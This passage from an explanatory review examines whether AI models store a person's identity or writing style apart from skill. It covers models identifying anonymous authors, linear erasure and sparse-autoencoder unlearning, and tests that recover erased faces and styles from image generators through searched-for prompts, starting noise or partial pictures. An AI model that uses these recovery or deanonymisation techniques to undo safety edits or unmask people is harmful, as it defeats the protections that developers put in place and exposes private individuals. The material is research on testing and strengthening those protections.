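Desai and colleagues found this pattern throughout. They gave the models only people's names or usernames and asked for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 later identified who wrote 92 percent of stories by people it had rated as very familiar, but under 2 percent of texts by people it had rated as completely unfamiliar. On Reddit, these ratings predicted success better than how often someone had posted. But more reasoning helped Fable identify people it had rated as slightly familiar. Its accuracy on their comments rose from 8 percent at low effort to 38 percent at the maximum, although there were only 19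 such accounts.

The same knowledge also helps the model imitate people. For each of 565 Reddit users, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and the forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then asked Opus who had written the comments. Of the 166 users whom Opus both rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, it named 45 percent from at least one imitation. It named none of the 149 users who were neither familiar nor recognised.

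This is the most direct support for the claim that style and recognisability go together. It doesn't show that they always do, since more than half of the imitations of well-known users failed even with two attempts each, though those imitations may have been poor. The test also used the same model as writer and judge, and the judge could have recognised users by their favourite topics rather than their style.

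Something similar happens when one model learns from another. Fable, Opus and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. American agencies report that Kimi K3's developer trained it on data from Claude, and its writing was also closest to a Claude model's in a separate count of common words and punctuation. The style Kimi K3 had learned led the three models to name Claude, which had not written the texts.

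The journalist Kelsey Piper reached much the same conclusion about familiarity by testing a model on her own writing. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she says she gave Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, 125 words from an unpublished draft about a television series, and it named her as the author. A friend got the same result on his own computer, so her account details were not the cause. Claude also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review and, after about 500 words, a fantasy novel, though she wasn't known for writing in any of these genres.

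It even recognised a college application essay from 15 years earlier. That example is less convincing evidence about style, because the essay was about competitive debating, which Piper had mentioned in her published work. She found many of the models' explanations absurd. Claude told her, for instance, that effective altruists, whose movement she is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed. She suspects that the models pick up on small habits of prose and invent the explanations afterwards.

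Models that recognise a person's recent writing may not recognise their old writing. The blog post *Automated Deanonymization is Here* reports that several models recognised its writer from three recent passages, but not from any of four college application drafts written in 2003. The writer attributes this to a change in his style. So few examples can't show how long a style usually lasts, but they do show that a description of a person's style may need to specify the period it covers.

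Piper gave Claude passages by friends who publish little under their real names, and it could not name them. Such people are anonymous only to a model that has to answer from memory, because someone who has a sample of their writing can supply it. Miralles-González and colleagues' method needs just one text per candidate. Lermen and colleagues instead let models search the web for facts that people had revealed about themselves, and correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users after removing direct identifiers from their profiles.

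Whether a style reveals its author therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. If a developer removed the novelist's name from a model that imitates her but left her style, the model might no longer be able to identify whose style it was using. Her readers would still recognise her style, and so would any other model trained on her books.

### Styles that many people share

Writing style can also lead a model to the writer's friends instead of the writer. Claude failed to identify one of Piper's friends from her messages in a private chat channel, but guessed two of her close friends who used the same channel, one of them Piper. It guessed another member of the group from a second friend's writing. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits from their subculture.

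The arithmetic is different when writers share habits. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 candidate writers belong to one circle and all have the same nine habits. A story with those habits then has a 97.5 percent probability of coming from the circle, but just under a 5 percent probability of coming from any particular member. Adding more habits that all 20 share would not help identify the writer, because that requires something that distinguishes one member from the other 19.

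Fable was similarly better at identifying which company's model wrote a text than at identifying the exact model. It named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, from these and other companies. This second result is probably partly because those models were too new for Fable to have learned much about them.

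The more people share a style, the less it reveals about any one of them. Many painters have used Impressionist brushwork, and thousands of novelists have written in a hard-boiled detective voice. A model can learn either style from many people's work and use it without identifying any of them. The sceptical argument applies only to imitating one particular person's style.

Linguists disagree about how much of that manner is individual. According to Yadav and colleagues, Labov regarded idiolects as reflecting the language of a community, so that one person's style is a particular mixture of group styles. Hudson treated individuals as primary and thought group styles emerge when similar individuals are put together. If Labov is right, a model could learn every ingredient of the novelist's style from other people, without being trained on her books. To imitate her faithfully, it would still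 have to combine those ingredients in her proportions, and readers who knew her work could recognise her by the mixture.

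## Whether models store identity apart from skill

The four views differ first on what is inside the network. To remove a person from a trained model, someone has to find a part of it that corresponds to that person and that the model can work without. Researchers look for this in the activations, testing whether a program can identify a person from them and whether changing them removes that person from the output.

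### Hiding an identity from linear classifiers

A linear classifier, the simplest program for reading activations, multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose researchers record a language model's activations on many passages, half of them by the novelist. *LEACE* (2023) presents a formula for the smallest edit to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from distinguishing her passages from the rest.

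Let $x'$ be an edited activation vector, and let $z$ be 1 for her passages and 0 for the others. The edit has to make the cross-covariance between the two zero, which is the same as giving both groups the same average vector:

$$\text{Cov}(x', z) = 0 \iff \mathbb{E}[x' \mid z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[x' \mid z = 0]$$

If each number has the same average in both groups, so does any weighted sum of the numbers. A linear classifier then can't do better than giving every passage the same score, as long as the measure of error is convex.

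The edit itself is

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The matrix $P$ picks out the part along the line between the two group averages, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ restores the original scale.

Suppose that after rescaling, her passages average $(0.3, 0.4)$ and the others average $(-0.3, -0.4)$. The line between the two averages has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A passage at $(1, 2)$ has a component of $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$ in that direction, and subtracting it leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$. Subtracting each average's own component in that direction moves both averages to $(0, 0)$.

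In a test on short biographies, LEACE hid the subjects' gender from linear classifiers that read the activations of BERT, a language model. The activations still mostly revealed the subjects' professions.

However, nonlinear traces can survive. Suppose one number in the activations measures how far a sentence's length departs from the average, and the novelist alternates between very short and very long sentences. Her values are $-2$ and $2$, while other people's are $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Both groups average zero, so this number already meets the condition and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Squaring it gives 4 for her and 0.25 for everyone else. The later layers of a neural network can compute nonlinear functions such as squaring, so the model may still be able to use information that LEACE has hidden from a linear classifier.

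The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear classifier trained and tested on those data must fail, so its failure doesn't show whether a classifier would also fail on new passages.

### When style and identity go together

He and colleagues also prove a result that bears directly on the title question, although they apply it to images. It concerns erasing one yes-or-no property while keeping another that tends to occur with it.

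Suppose 90 percent of the novelist's passages have clipped sentences, compared with 20 percent of other people's. The model's style score is 1 for clipped passages and 0 for the rest. The score averages 0.9 for her and 0.2 for the others, but LEACE requires the averages to be equal. Destroying the score would make them equal, but so would lowering it by 0.7 for all her passages, which gives 0.3 for the clipped ones and $-0.7$ for the rest, an average of 0.2. The score then still registers style, but a clipped passage scores 0.3 if she wrote it and 1 if somebody else did, so anyone who compares passages in the same style can pick out hers.

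According to the theorem, this conflict is unavoidable when the two properties are associated. If a linear classifier can still detect the style, no edit can hide the author both across all passages and among passages in the same style. The researchers' method, TC-LEACE, is designed to hide the author only among passages in the same style. It applies one fixed edit to all passages, which removes the differences between the author's passages and other people's within each style.

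What remains is the association itself, since a clipped passage is more likely to be hers. Take one passage by her and one by someone else at random. Someone who knows only whether each is clipped can rank hers as the likelier with this success rate, counting ties as half:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|0.9 - 0.2|}{2} = 0.85$$

No edit that fully preserves the style signal can lower this figure. This supports the sceptics' argument, but the problem is small when many other people write in the same style. If 85 percent of other people's passages were clipped too, the figure would be 0.525, barely better than guessing.

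He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image encoders. With all four, the erased attribute remained detectable among pictures that shared the other attribute in the pair. The attributes were general properties of the pictures, so the experiment did not test whether an individual remained identifiable.

### Splitting activations into features

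LEACE needs labelled examples of whatever it removes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels and tries to split the activations into recognisable parts. It has two halves, an encoder that turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

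The TopK function keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to reduce the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, with a small extra term that helps unused features become active again. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the rebuilt vector is a sum of a few of them. Because only $k$ features can be used at once, the SAE rebuilds vectors best if each feature captures something that recurs often, such as the outlines in cartoons.

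In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAEs to remove styles and objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They worked with a copy of the model fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 50 styles with 20 objects. They generated pictures from 81,600 prompts and recorded the activations of two cross-attention blocks at each of 50 denoising steps. Each block produces a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, and the SAE treats every position as a separate example. They trained one SAE for styles and another for objects because a different block worked best for each.

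To find the features for a style such as Cartoon, the researchers calculate each feature's share of the total activation in cartoon pictures and subtract its share in other pictures. A feature with 4 percent of the activation in cartoons and 0.1 percent elsewhere scores 0.039. Most features score close to zero. For styles, they select only the features that score above the 99.999th percentile.

While the model generates a picture, the program checks whether a selected feature exceeds its average level. If so, it multiplies the feature by a negative number, which reverses the feature's contribution. The decoder then turns the changed features back into activations for the rest of the network.

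Cywiński and Deja compared SAeUron with methods including ESD, UCE and SalUn, which retrains selected weights. The benchmark's image classifiers judged the results. In the table, "other kind" means objects when the target is a style, and styles when it is an object:

| Target | Method | Target removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
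| Style | ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Style | UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| Object | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Object | ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Object | UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

SAeUron removed styles with very little damage to anything else. Maps of where the features were active also suggest that the model keeps style and content partly apart. Features for a style were active on its characteristic patterns in the background but not on the object, while features for a butterfly were active on the butterfly across different styles.

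But the benchmark makes separation easier than it would be for a real artist. Many of its styles, such as Cartoon, Bricks and Watercolor, don't belong to anyone, and the model has seen each of them applied to the same 20 objects. A painter's style usually comes with her favourite subjects. Features outside the selected set also contained relevant information, since a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen features still recognised objects much better than chance.

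*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task on the same benchmark: removing one combination, such as dogs in Cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in Cartoon style. Removing a painter's face from a model while keeping her brushwork on other subjects would be a similar problem. In the paper's tests, SAeUron removed the combination 63 percent of the time but scored only 17 percent on keeping other objects in the same style. The researchers attribute this to related concepts sharing features.

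They therefore trained an SAE with labels. An added loss pulls together the codes for pictures with the same combination of object and style, and pushes apart the codes for different combinations, even those that share the object or the style. This SAE removed the target 94 percent of the time and scored 93 percent for keeping other objects in the same style.

Both SAEs read activations from the same image generator, so much of the overlap came from how researchers had trained the first SAE. This is encouraging for editors, because it shows that a better tool can make finer distinctions. It also means that an SAE's features are not a direct list of what the generator stores separately.

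### Removing eight celebrities

In November 2026, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues published *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, which uses an SAE to remove individual people from Stable Diffusion 1.4 through its text encoder. They trained the SAE on the encoder's ninth layer with 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities and reused it for every person they removed. Training took about two hours.

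To remove Barack Obama, for example, Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS) compares prompts that name him with all the others. It selects the 48 features that best distinguish the two groups. At each token position $t$, it subtracts the features' average $\mu_t$ over the other prompts from their average over the Obama prompts. It then scales this difference to length one to get his identity direction $\hat{d}_t$.

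When someone enters a prompt, CFS measures how far each token's features $z_t$ lie in that direction and subtracts the excess:

$$\alpha_t = \max\big((z_t - \mu_t) \cdot \hat{d}_t,\; 0\big), \qquad z_t^{\text{new}} = z_t - s\,\alpha_t\,\hat{d}_t$$

The strength $s$ lies between 0 and 1. The decoder converts the change into an adjustment to the text encoder's activations, and the image network receives the resulting text encoding.

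If two features average $(1, 2)$ over ordinary prompts and $(4, 6)$ over prompts about Obama, the difference is $(3, 4)$, so $\hat{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A token at $(3, 5)$ is $(2, 3)$ away from the ordinary average, which gives $\alpha = 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6$. At full strength, the edit moves it to $(0.84, 2.12)$, where it matches the ordinary average along this direction. A token at $(2, 2)$, perhaps from another politician's name, has $\alpha = 0.6$ and moves only a sixth as far, and a token with $\alpha = 0$ doesn't move.

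The researchers removed eight people, one at a time: the politicians Barack Obama and Joe Biden, the actors Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper, the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and the businessmen Bill Gates and Elon Musk. For each, they chose four similar people to check whether the removal also damaged pictures of them. They used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to measure how similar the faces in pictures made with CFS were to those in the unedited model's pictures. The average similarity was 0.160 for the removed people and 0.760 for the similar ones.

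The gap is large, but the averages leave out pictures in which ArcFace found no face, which made up 20.8 percent of the pictures of removed people and 3.4 percent of the others. In those pictures, CFS may have done more than replace one person's face with another's. The unedited model was also inconsistent. When the researchers worded a prompt in three different ways, its pictures of the same person had similarities of roughly 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the person. Most of the eight people were between 0.45 and 0.66, but for someone near the bottom of the range, a low score after removal is little evidence that the removal worked.

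CFS also did less damage than other methods. At full strength, it reduced the match between pictures and prompts, as measured by CLIP, by 31 percent for the removed people and by about 1 percent for similar people and generic prompts. Concept Steerers, an earlier SAE method that subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the prompt, reduced the match by 48 and 45 percent respectively, and ESD reduced it by 39 and 13 percent. Across 10,000 everyday captions, CFS raised the average FID only from 15.71 to 16.11.

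### What an identity direction contains

Most of the eight identity directions overlapped little, which helps to explain why removing one person usually left the others intact. The exception was Messi and Ronaldo, whose directions overlapped more, so an edit for one is more likely to affect the other. Their overlap is plausible because they are footballers of the same generation who often appear in the same texts and pictures.

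The directions also respond to descriptions of a person, not only to names. The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 percent as strong a signal in Musk's direction as his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55 percent. Gates's name produced little signal there. In a sample picture, CFS removed Musk's likeness when the prompt mentioned only Tesla's chief executive, which a filter on his name would miss.

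This makes CFS harder to evade, but it also shows that the direction mixes the name link with stored facts. If Musk left Tesla, the edit could affect pictures of his successor. It might also affect prompts about Tesla that should not produce a picture of him.

No single feature stood for Musk. When the researchers varied the number of features in his direction, ten or fewer had almost no effect at any setting they tried. At the settings they used for the main tests, even 30 removed almost nothing, and 48 worked best. By contrast, SAeUron selected an average of about two features per object. The two methods use different SAEs in different parts of the model, so this doesn't prove that people are more complicated than objects. But someone who edits a model by looking for one feature per person may miss most of what identifies that person.

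The SAE may not be essential either. In a separate comparison, Shivam and colleagues applied the same projection directly to the text encoder's raw activations:

| Measure | With SAE features | With raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in match with the removed person's prompts | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Drop for similar people and generic prompts | 0.65% | 0.78% |
| Face similarity kept for similar people | 0.848 | 0.722 |

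The raw version erased slightly more but preserved neighbours less well. The activations evidently contain a direction for a person even without an SAE, and the SAE makes the edit more selective.

For all eight people, CFS changes only how the model encodes the prompt. The image network keeps whatever it learned about their faces, and an input that bypasses the text encoder would bypass the edit. The researchers intend CFS for services that control their own models. They also tried it on Van Gogh's style but give only sample pictures, so the numerical evidence about individuals covers only their likeness.

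### Why detecting a concept is easier than changing it

In June 2026, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that sparse autoencoders are much better at detecting concepts than at removing them. Features for horses marked the right part of a picture, and did so more precisely as the picture took shape, but changing those features often ruined the picture.

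They traced the damage to activations that the image network would not normally produce. SAeUron multiplies features by negative numbers, from $-1$ to $-30$ for objects. With the median multiplier, 27.6 percent of the resulting values fell outside the distribution of ordinary activations. For an SAE on a newer model, SDXL Turbo, the figure was 83.7 percent. The later layers, trained on ordinary activations, turned the unusual ones into grey patches, blurred shapes or nearly blank images. An automated judge found such flaws in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2 percent of the unedited model's.

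To test whether the intervention was at fault, Cassano and colleagues kept the SAE but used it only as a detector. Wherever it found a horse, they replaced the activations with those from a random position elsewhere in the same picture. The share of flawed pictures fell from 57 to 16.3 percent. The target disappeared 85 percent of the time, about as often as with SAeUron (87 percent) in the same tests.

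Even a good detector missed some of the positions that held information about the target. Overwriting only the positions it marked removed the target 49 percent of the time. Adding a margin of one position around them raised this to 85 percent, because information about an object spreads to its surroundings. An attacker could still undo much of the removal by optimising five extra tokens at the start of the prompt, which cut SAeUron's removal rate from 84 to 34 percent and the replacement method's from 85 to 28 percent.

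These tests covered 20 kinds of object, so they apply only partly to individual people. One kind was "Humans", for which 31.4 percent of pictures had flaws with or without the replacement method. But removing humans in general is a different task from removing Obama. A user who asks for a portrait should still get a portrait of somebody, and overwriting the marked positions with background would leave a gap instead.

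The problem with unusual activations is more likely to carry over, since it comes from the size of the change rather than from what the feature represents. CFS should be less prone to it because it never pushes a token past the ordinary average along the person's direction. SAeUron's style edits may also be safer than its object edits, because the style edits all use the mildest multiplier, $-1$. Cassano and colleagues did not test CFS or the removal of styles, so neither idea has direct support yet. The missing faces in a fifth of CFS's pictures could be caused by the same problem, or the person may simply be far away or turned to one side.

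### People and authors in language models

Language models show a similar gap between detection and control. Cassano and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which SAEs steered language models less well than simple methods such as prompting. They also cite an experiment in which changing features related to refusal made a model safer but worse at unrelated tasks, whichever features the researchers changed.

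Some features in language models respond to familiar people. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models and found features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. The same features worked for athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar ones. Such a feature could help a developer make a model respond as if the novelist were unfamiliar. But it responds the same way to every unfamiliar name, so it would not isolate her, and the facts about her would remain in the weights.

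Evidence on writing style comes from models that recognise authors. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) tests models that started from the same encoder and learned from the same academic papers, but compared texts in different ways. One averaged the token vectors in each text and compared the averages, while another compared the texts token by token. The token-by-token model found 49 percent of the matching texts among its first 20 results, and the averaging model found 12 percent.

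The researchers first checked whether the better model had learned more about style. They trained linear probes, which are simple programs that predict a property from a model's activations, to estimate word length, punctuation, the frequency of words such as "the", and other habits. The probes did equally well on all the models at every layer, and just as well on an encoder that had not been trained to recognise authors. Since all the models contained this information, its presence could not explain why one model used it so much better.

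To find out where the models used it, the researchers gave them a text by the wrong authors and replaced the activations at one layer with those from a text by the right ones. If the model then preferred the right authors, that layer contained the information needed for the choice. The replacement worked reliably from about layer 10 in the model that averaged its tokens, but only from layer 15 or 16 in the models that compared tokens or pairs of tokens.

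So authorship had no fixed location, even with the same encoder and texts. Removing readable traces of punctuation from one layer might not affect anything the model relied on. The experiment used only 148 sets of short passages, and it concerned the style of teams, because most academic papers have several authors. It also replaced whole layers, which can show how deep in the network authorship information lies but not whether anyone could separate it from the ability to write. These encoders don't write, and a model that imitates the novelist may organise her style differently.

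### From finding a person to removing one

A classifier can detect the novelist in a model's activations from any reliable clue, even one the model doesn't use to imitate her, so the clue behind a perfectly accurate classifier may still be the wrong thing to remove. A targeted edit requires detecting her, but it also requires finding everything the model uses to imitate her, including copies of the same information elsewhere, and changing it without disturbing the writing.

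The CFS results show that Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder contains something specific enough to each celebrity that changing it removes most of the likeness and leaves similar people recognisable, at least when the prompt names or describes the person. No equally direct result exists for one writer's style in a language model.

If a company's aim is to control outputs, it may not need to alter the model's activations. A detector that recognises a novelist's style in them could stop the model before it finishes an imitation.

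## Whether an erased style or face can be recovered from image models

If an edited image generator draws a plain landscape when asked for a Van Gogh, it may have lost his style, or it may only have stopped connecting the style with his name. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters, so a coherent picture of something else doesn't prove that the style is gone.

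### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure could work. In *avoidance*, the edit redirects the prompt's influence on the picture, and the model may still be able to produce the concept. In *destruction*, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce the concept, whatever the prompt.

Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of the difference. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

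$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\, P(c \mid x)$$

Destruction lowers the first factor, which is how readily the model produces the picture without a prompt, and avoidance lowers the second, which is how well the prompt fits the picture.

Suppose that 1 percent of the pictures a model makes without a prompt look like Van Gogh's. His name fits those pictures with a value of 0.9 and all others with 0.001. Given his name, the probability of a picture in his style is

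$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90$$

An avoidance edit that lowers the 0.9 to 0.001 reduces the chance that his name produces his style to 1 percent. But another input may still fit his pictures as well as his name used to, and that input would produce his style 90 percent of the time. If a destructive edit instead makes his pictures ten thousand times rarer, his name and any other input that fits them equally well will each produce his style only 0.09 percent of the time.

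A method's aim doesn't show whether it destroys the model's knowledge of a concept or only makes the model avoid it. In Lu and colleagues' tests, ESD behaved like avoidance, although its aim of making pictures of a concept less likely sounds like destruction. Gandikota and colleagues derived ESD from that aim but trained the model only on its response to the concept's name.

### Seven methods and several ways back

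Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They removed one concept at a time and did not test erasing any person's likeness.

Their seven methods included UCE and both versions of ESD. RECE extends the kind of direct calculation that UCE uses, repeating it to catch other embeddings that would still produce the concept. The remaining three change the model more aggressively:

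- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting pictures of the concept.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back, trains the model against them and repeats the cycle before a final round of erasure.

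The researchers then tried to recover each concept in four ways. The first test searches for an input that makes the edited model produce the concept without using its usual name. The next two give the model part of a picture, one with a patch missing and the other with only the first steps of generation completed, and check what the model adds. The fourth adds extra randomness during generation so that the process strays further from its usual path.

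An image classifier judged whether the result showed the erased object. The last column gives its accuracy on concepts that were meant to stay:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
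| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, UCE and STEREO look almost equally successful at erasing an object. After the search for inputs that bring the object back, the classifier recognised it in 71.2 percent of UCE's pictures and 6.3 percent of STEREO's, so UCE had mostly disconnected the object's name from the model's ability to draw it.

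These percentages cover only the ten objects. For the styles, the researchers used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the concept, and averaged these scores with those for the objects. The input search raised UCE's average from 22.4 to 30.7, about the same as the unedited model's 30.2. STEREO's average rose from 19.6 to 24.5.

Sample pictures give more direct evidence about Van Gogh. After UCE was used to erase his style, the style returned when the unedited model had completed only five of the 50 generation steps. The task-vector method resisted the input search well, but the edited model could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. That result is evidence about a stored work as much as a style, because the model was given the rest of a famous painting.

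### How much each test proves

Some of these tests give the model part of the answer. In the missing-patch test, the patch covered about a fifth of the picture, but the classifier scored the whole picture. It recognised the object between 62 and 69 percent of the time for every method, including gradient ascent, so this score is weak evidence of what the edited model could still draw.

The unfinished pictures pose a milder form of the same problem. Since the layout forms early, the unedited model may already have contributed the outline of a church. STEREO's 21.2 percent comes from pictures with ten completed steps, and the figure was 3.2 percent with five. The edited model evidently relied heavily on the partial picture, but it could still use it to finish an object that the editing was supposed to erase.

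The input search is easier to interpret because the same kind of search failed to bring out Van Gogh's style from Blank Canvas, a model Ren and colleagues trained almost entirely without art. A successful search on an edited model is therefore good evidence that the model still has much of what it needs to produce the style. A failed search is weaker evidence that the style is gone, since another method may still recover it. Lu and colleagues found cases where adding noise brought back a church after two kinds of input search had failed.

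### Why thorough erasure costs more

The three methods that best resisted the input search also did the most damage to the model's pictures of unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts in 75.0 percent of UCE's pictures but only 52.8 percent of STEREO's. For comparison, it recognised about 78 percent of the unedited model's pictures of the ten objects.

Avoidance should have fewer side effects because it changes how the model responds to one name, and most prompts don't contain that name. Destruction makes a whole range of pictures less likely, and that range may include some pictures of other concepts. In the Van Gogh example, pictures in the style of a painter who used similar strokes would also become less likely. Lu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

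Shared features probably don't account for all of the damage. Erasing Van Gogh with gradient ascent or STEREO made the model's pictures of churches worse, as well as its pictures in Picasso's style. A photograph of a church has little to do with Van Gogh's brushwork, so these methods may also have weakened the model more generally. Because the study ran each method at essentially one strength, it can't show how much of the trade-off a better method could avoid.

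### Removing a style and a face without relying on the prompt

In *VisualErase* (October 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues reported a method that largely avoids this trade-off in their own tests. They erased Van Gogh's style from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Taylor Swift's face from another.

VisualErase trains an image model on pairs of pictures. To erase Van Gogh's style, an image editor turns each painting-like picture into a realistic one with the same scene and layout. To erase Swift's face, the editor replaces it with an invented person's and keeps the pose, clothes and background. The model learns to turn a noisy version of the first picture in each pair into the second.

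The training target follows from the mixing formula for diffusion, $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\, \epsilon$. Any prediction of the noise implies a clean picture, which the program finds by subtracting the noise and rescaling. To make that clean picture the replacement $x'$, the model has to predict

$$\epsilon' = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{a_t}\, x'}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

For example, when $\sqrt{a_t} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-a_t} = 0.6$, a number in the picture with an original value of 0.5 and noise of 0.2 has a noisy value of $0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52$. If the replacement value is 0.2, the target noise is $(0.52 - 0.16)/0.6 = 0.6$. Removing that much noise gives $(0.52 - 0.36)/0.8 = 0.2$, which is the replacement value.

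The model is trained to do this both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps its predictions for the replacement pictures close to those of the unedited model.

Xiang and colleagues then ran seven recovery tests. Six look for alternative prompts or embeddings. The seventh, TINA+, uses no text at all and looks for starting noise from which the model will produce the concept. The table gives the highest recovery rate among the six text-based tests, followed by the rate without text:

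| Method | Van Gogh, with text | Van Gogh, without text | Swift, with text | Swift, without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 32% | 60% | 98% | 96% |
| STEREO | 4% | 46% | 0% | 94% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 8% | 6% |

In STEREO's results for Swift, none of the text-based tests recovered her face, but the test without text recovered it 94 percent of the time. Testing with prompts alone would have wrongly suggested that the face was gone.

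VisualErase's recovery rates for Swift were at most 8 percent, and some of these recoveries were errors by the celebrity detector. Three of the text-based tests produced a total of eight supposed recoveries, but the researchers show all eight pictures and judge that none looks like her. They don't attribute the 6 percent recovery rate in the test without text to detector errors, so some of her likeness may have survived.

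Testing the method's parts separately and together supports the distinction between avoidance and destruction. When the researchers trained the model only with captions, it learned to respond differently to words, but TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style 66 percent of the time. Training only with the empty prompt reduced this to 2 percent, and using both reduced it to zero.

VisualErase also had smaller side effects than STEREO. After Van Gogh was erased, FID on everyday pictures was 14.7 with VisualErase and 15.8 with STEREO, against 14.0 for the unedited model. After Swift was erased, the figures were 13.8 and 18.3. But testing on everyday pictures would not reveal whether the model had become worse at imitating other Post-Impressionists or depicting other blonde singers. The study also covers only one painter and one celebrity, and the researchers developed TINA+ themselves, so independent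 tests might find a recovery route they did not consider.

### Changing only the starting noise

TINA+ may bring the concept in from outside, since starting noise derived from a picture could carry information about that picture. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this point, using a recovery test that keeps the ordinary prompt and adjusts only the starting noise. The test covered six concepts, including Van Gogh's style but no people.

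Against ESD, the test succeeded 95 percent of the time when the search began from real pictures of the concept and 61 percent when it began from random noise, so most of the recoveries did not depend on the pictures. The test also succeeded more than half the time against each of eight earlier methods, including 60 percent of the time against STEREO. The rate fell to 44 percent against the researchers' own method, CeFlune, which changes only the parts of the network that respond most distinctively to the concept.

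An erased style or face can come back by accident through the starting noise. Image generators normally draw new random noise for every picture, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in a first test may produce the erased concept from another random draw. A company that checks one picture per prompt could easily miss this.

### Forgetting as interference

Psychologists use the term *retroactive interference* for the way new learning makes older memories harder to retrieve. *Forgetting is Competition* (Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image models with a method called SurgUn.

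To remove birds, for example, SurgUn trains the model to associate the word "bird" with a fixed set of 100 unrelated things, such as candles, cheese and buildings. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's noise prediction, $\epsilon_d$ the noise that would lead to one of these distractors and $\epsilon_u$ the noise that would lead to a bird, the loss is

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon_d \rVert^2 - \log \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon_u \rVert^2$$

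A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so training makes the error for the distractors small relative to the error for birds. The researchers first test which network block best balances forgetting and preservation, then change only that block.

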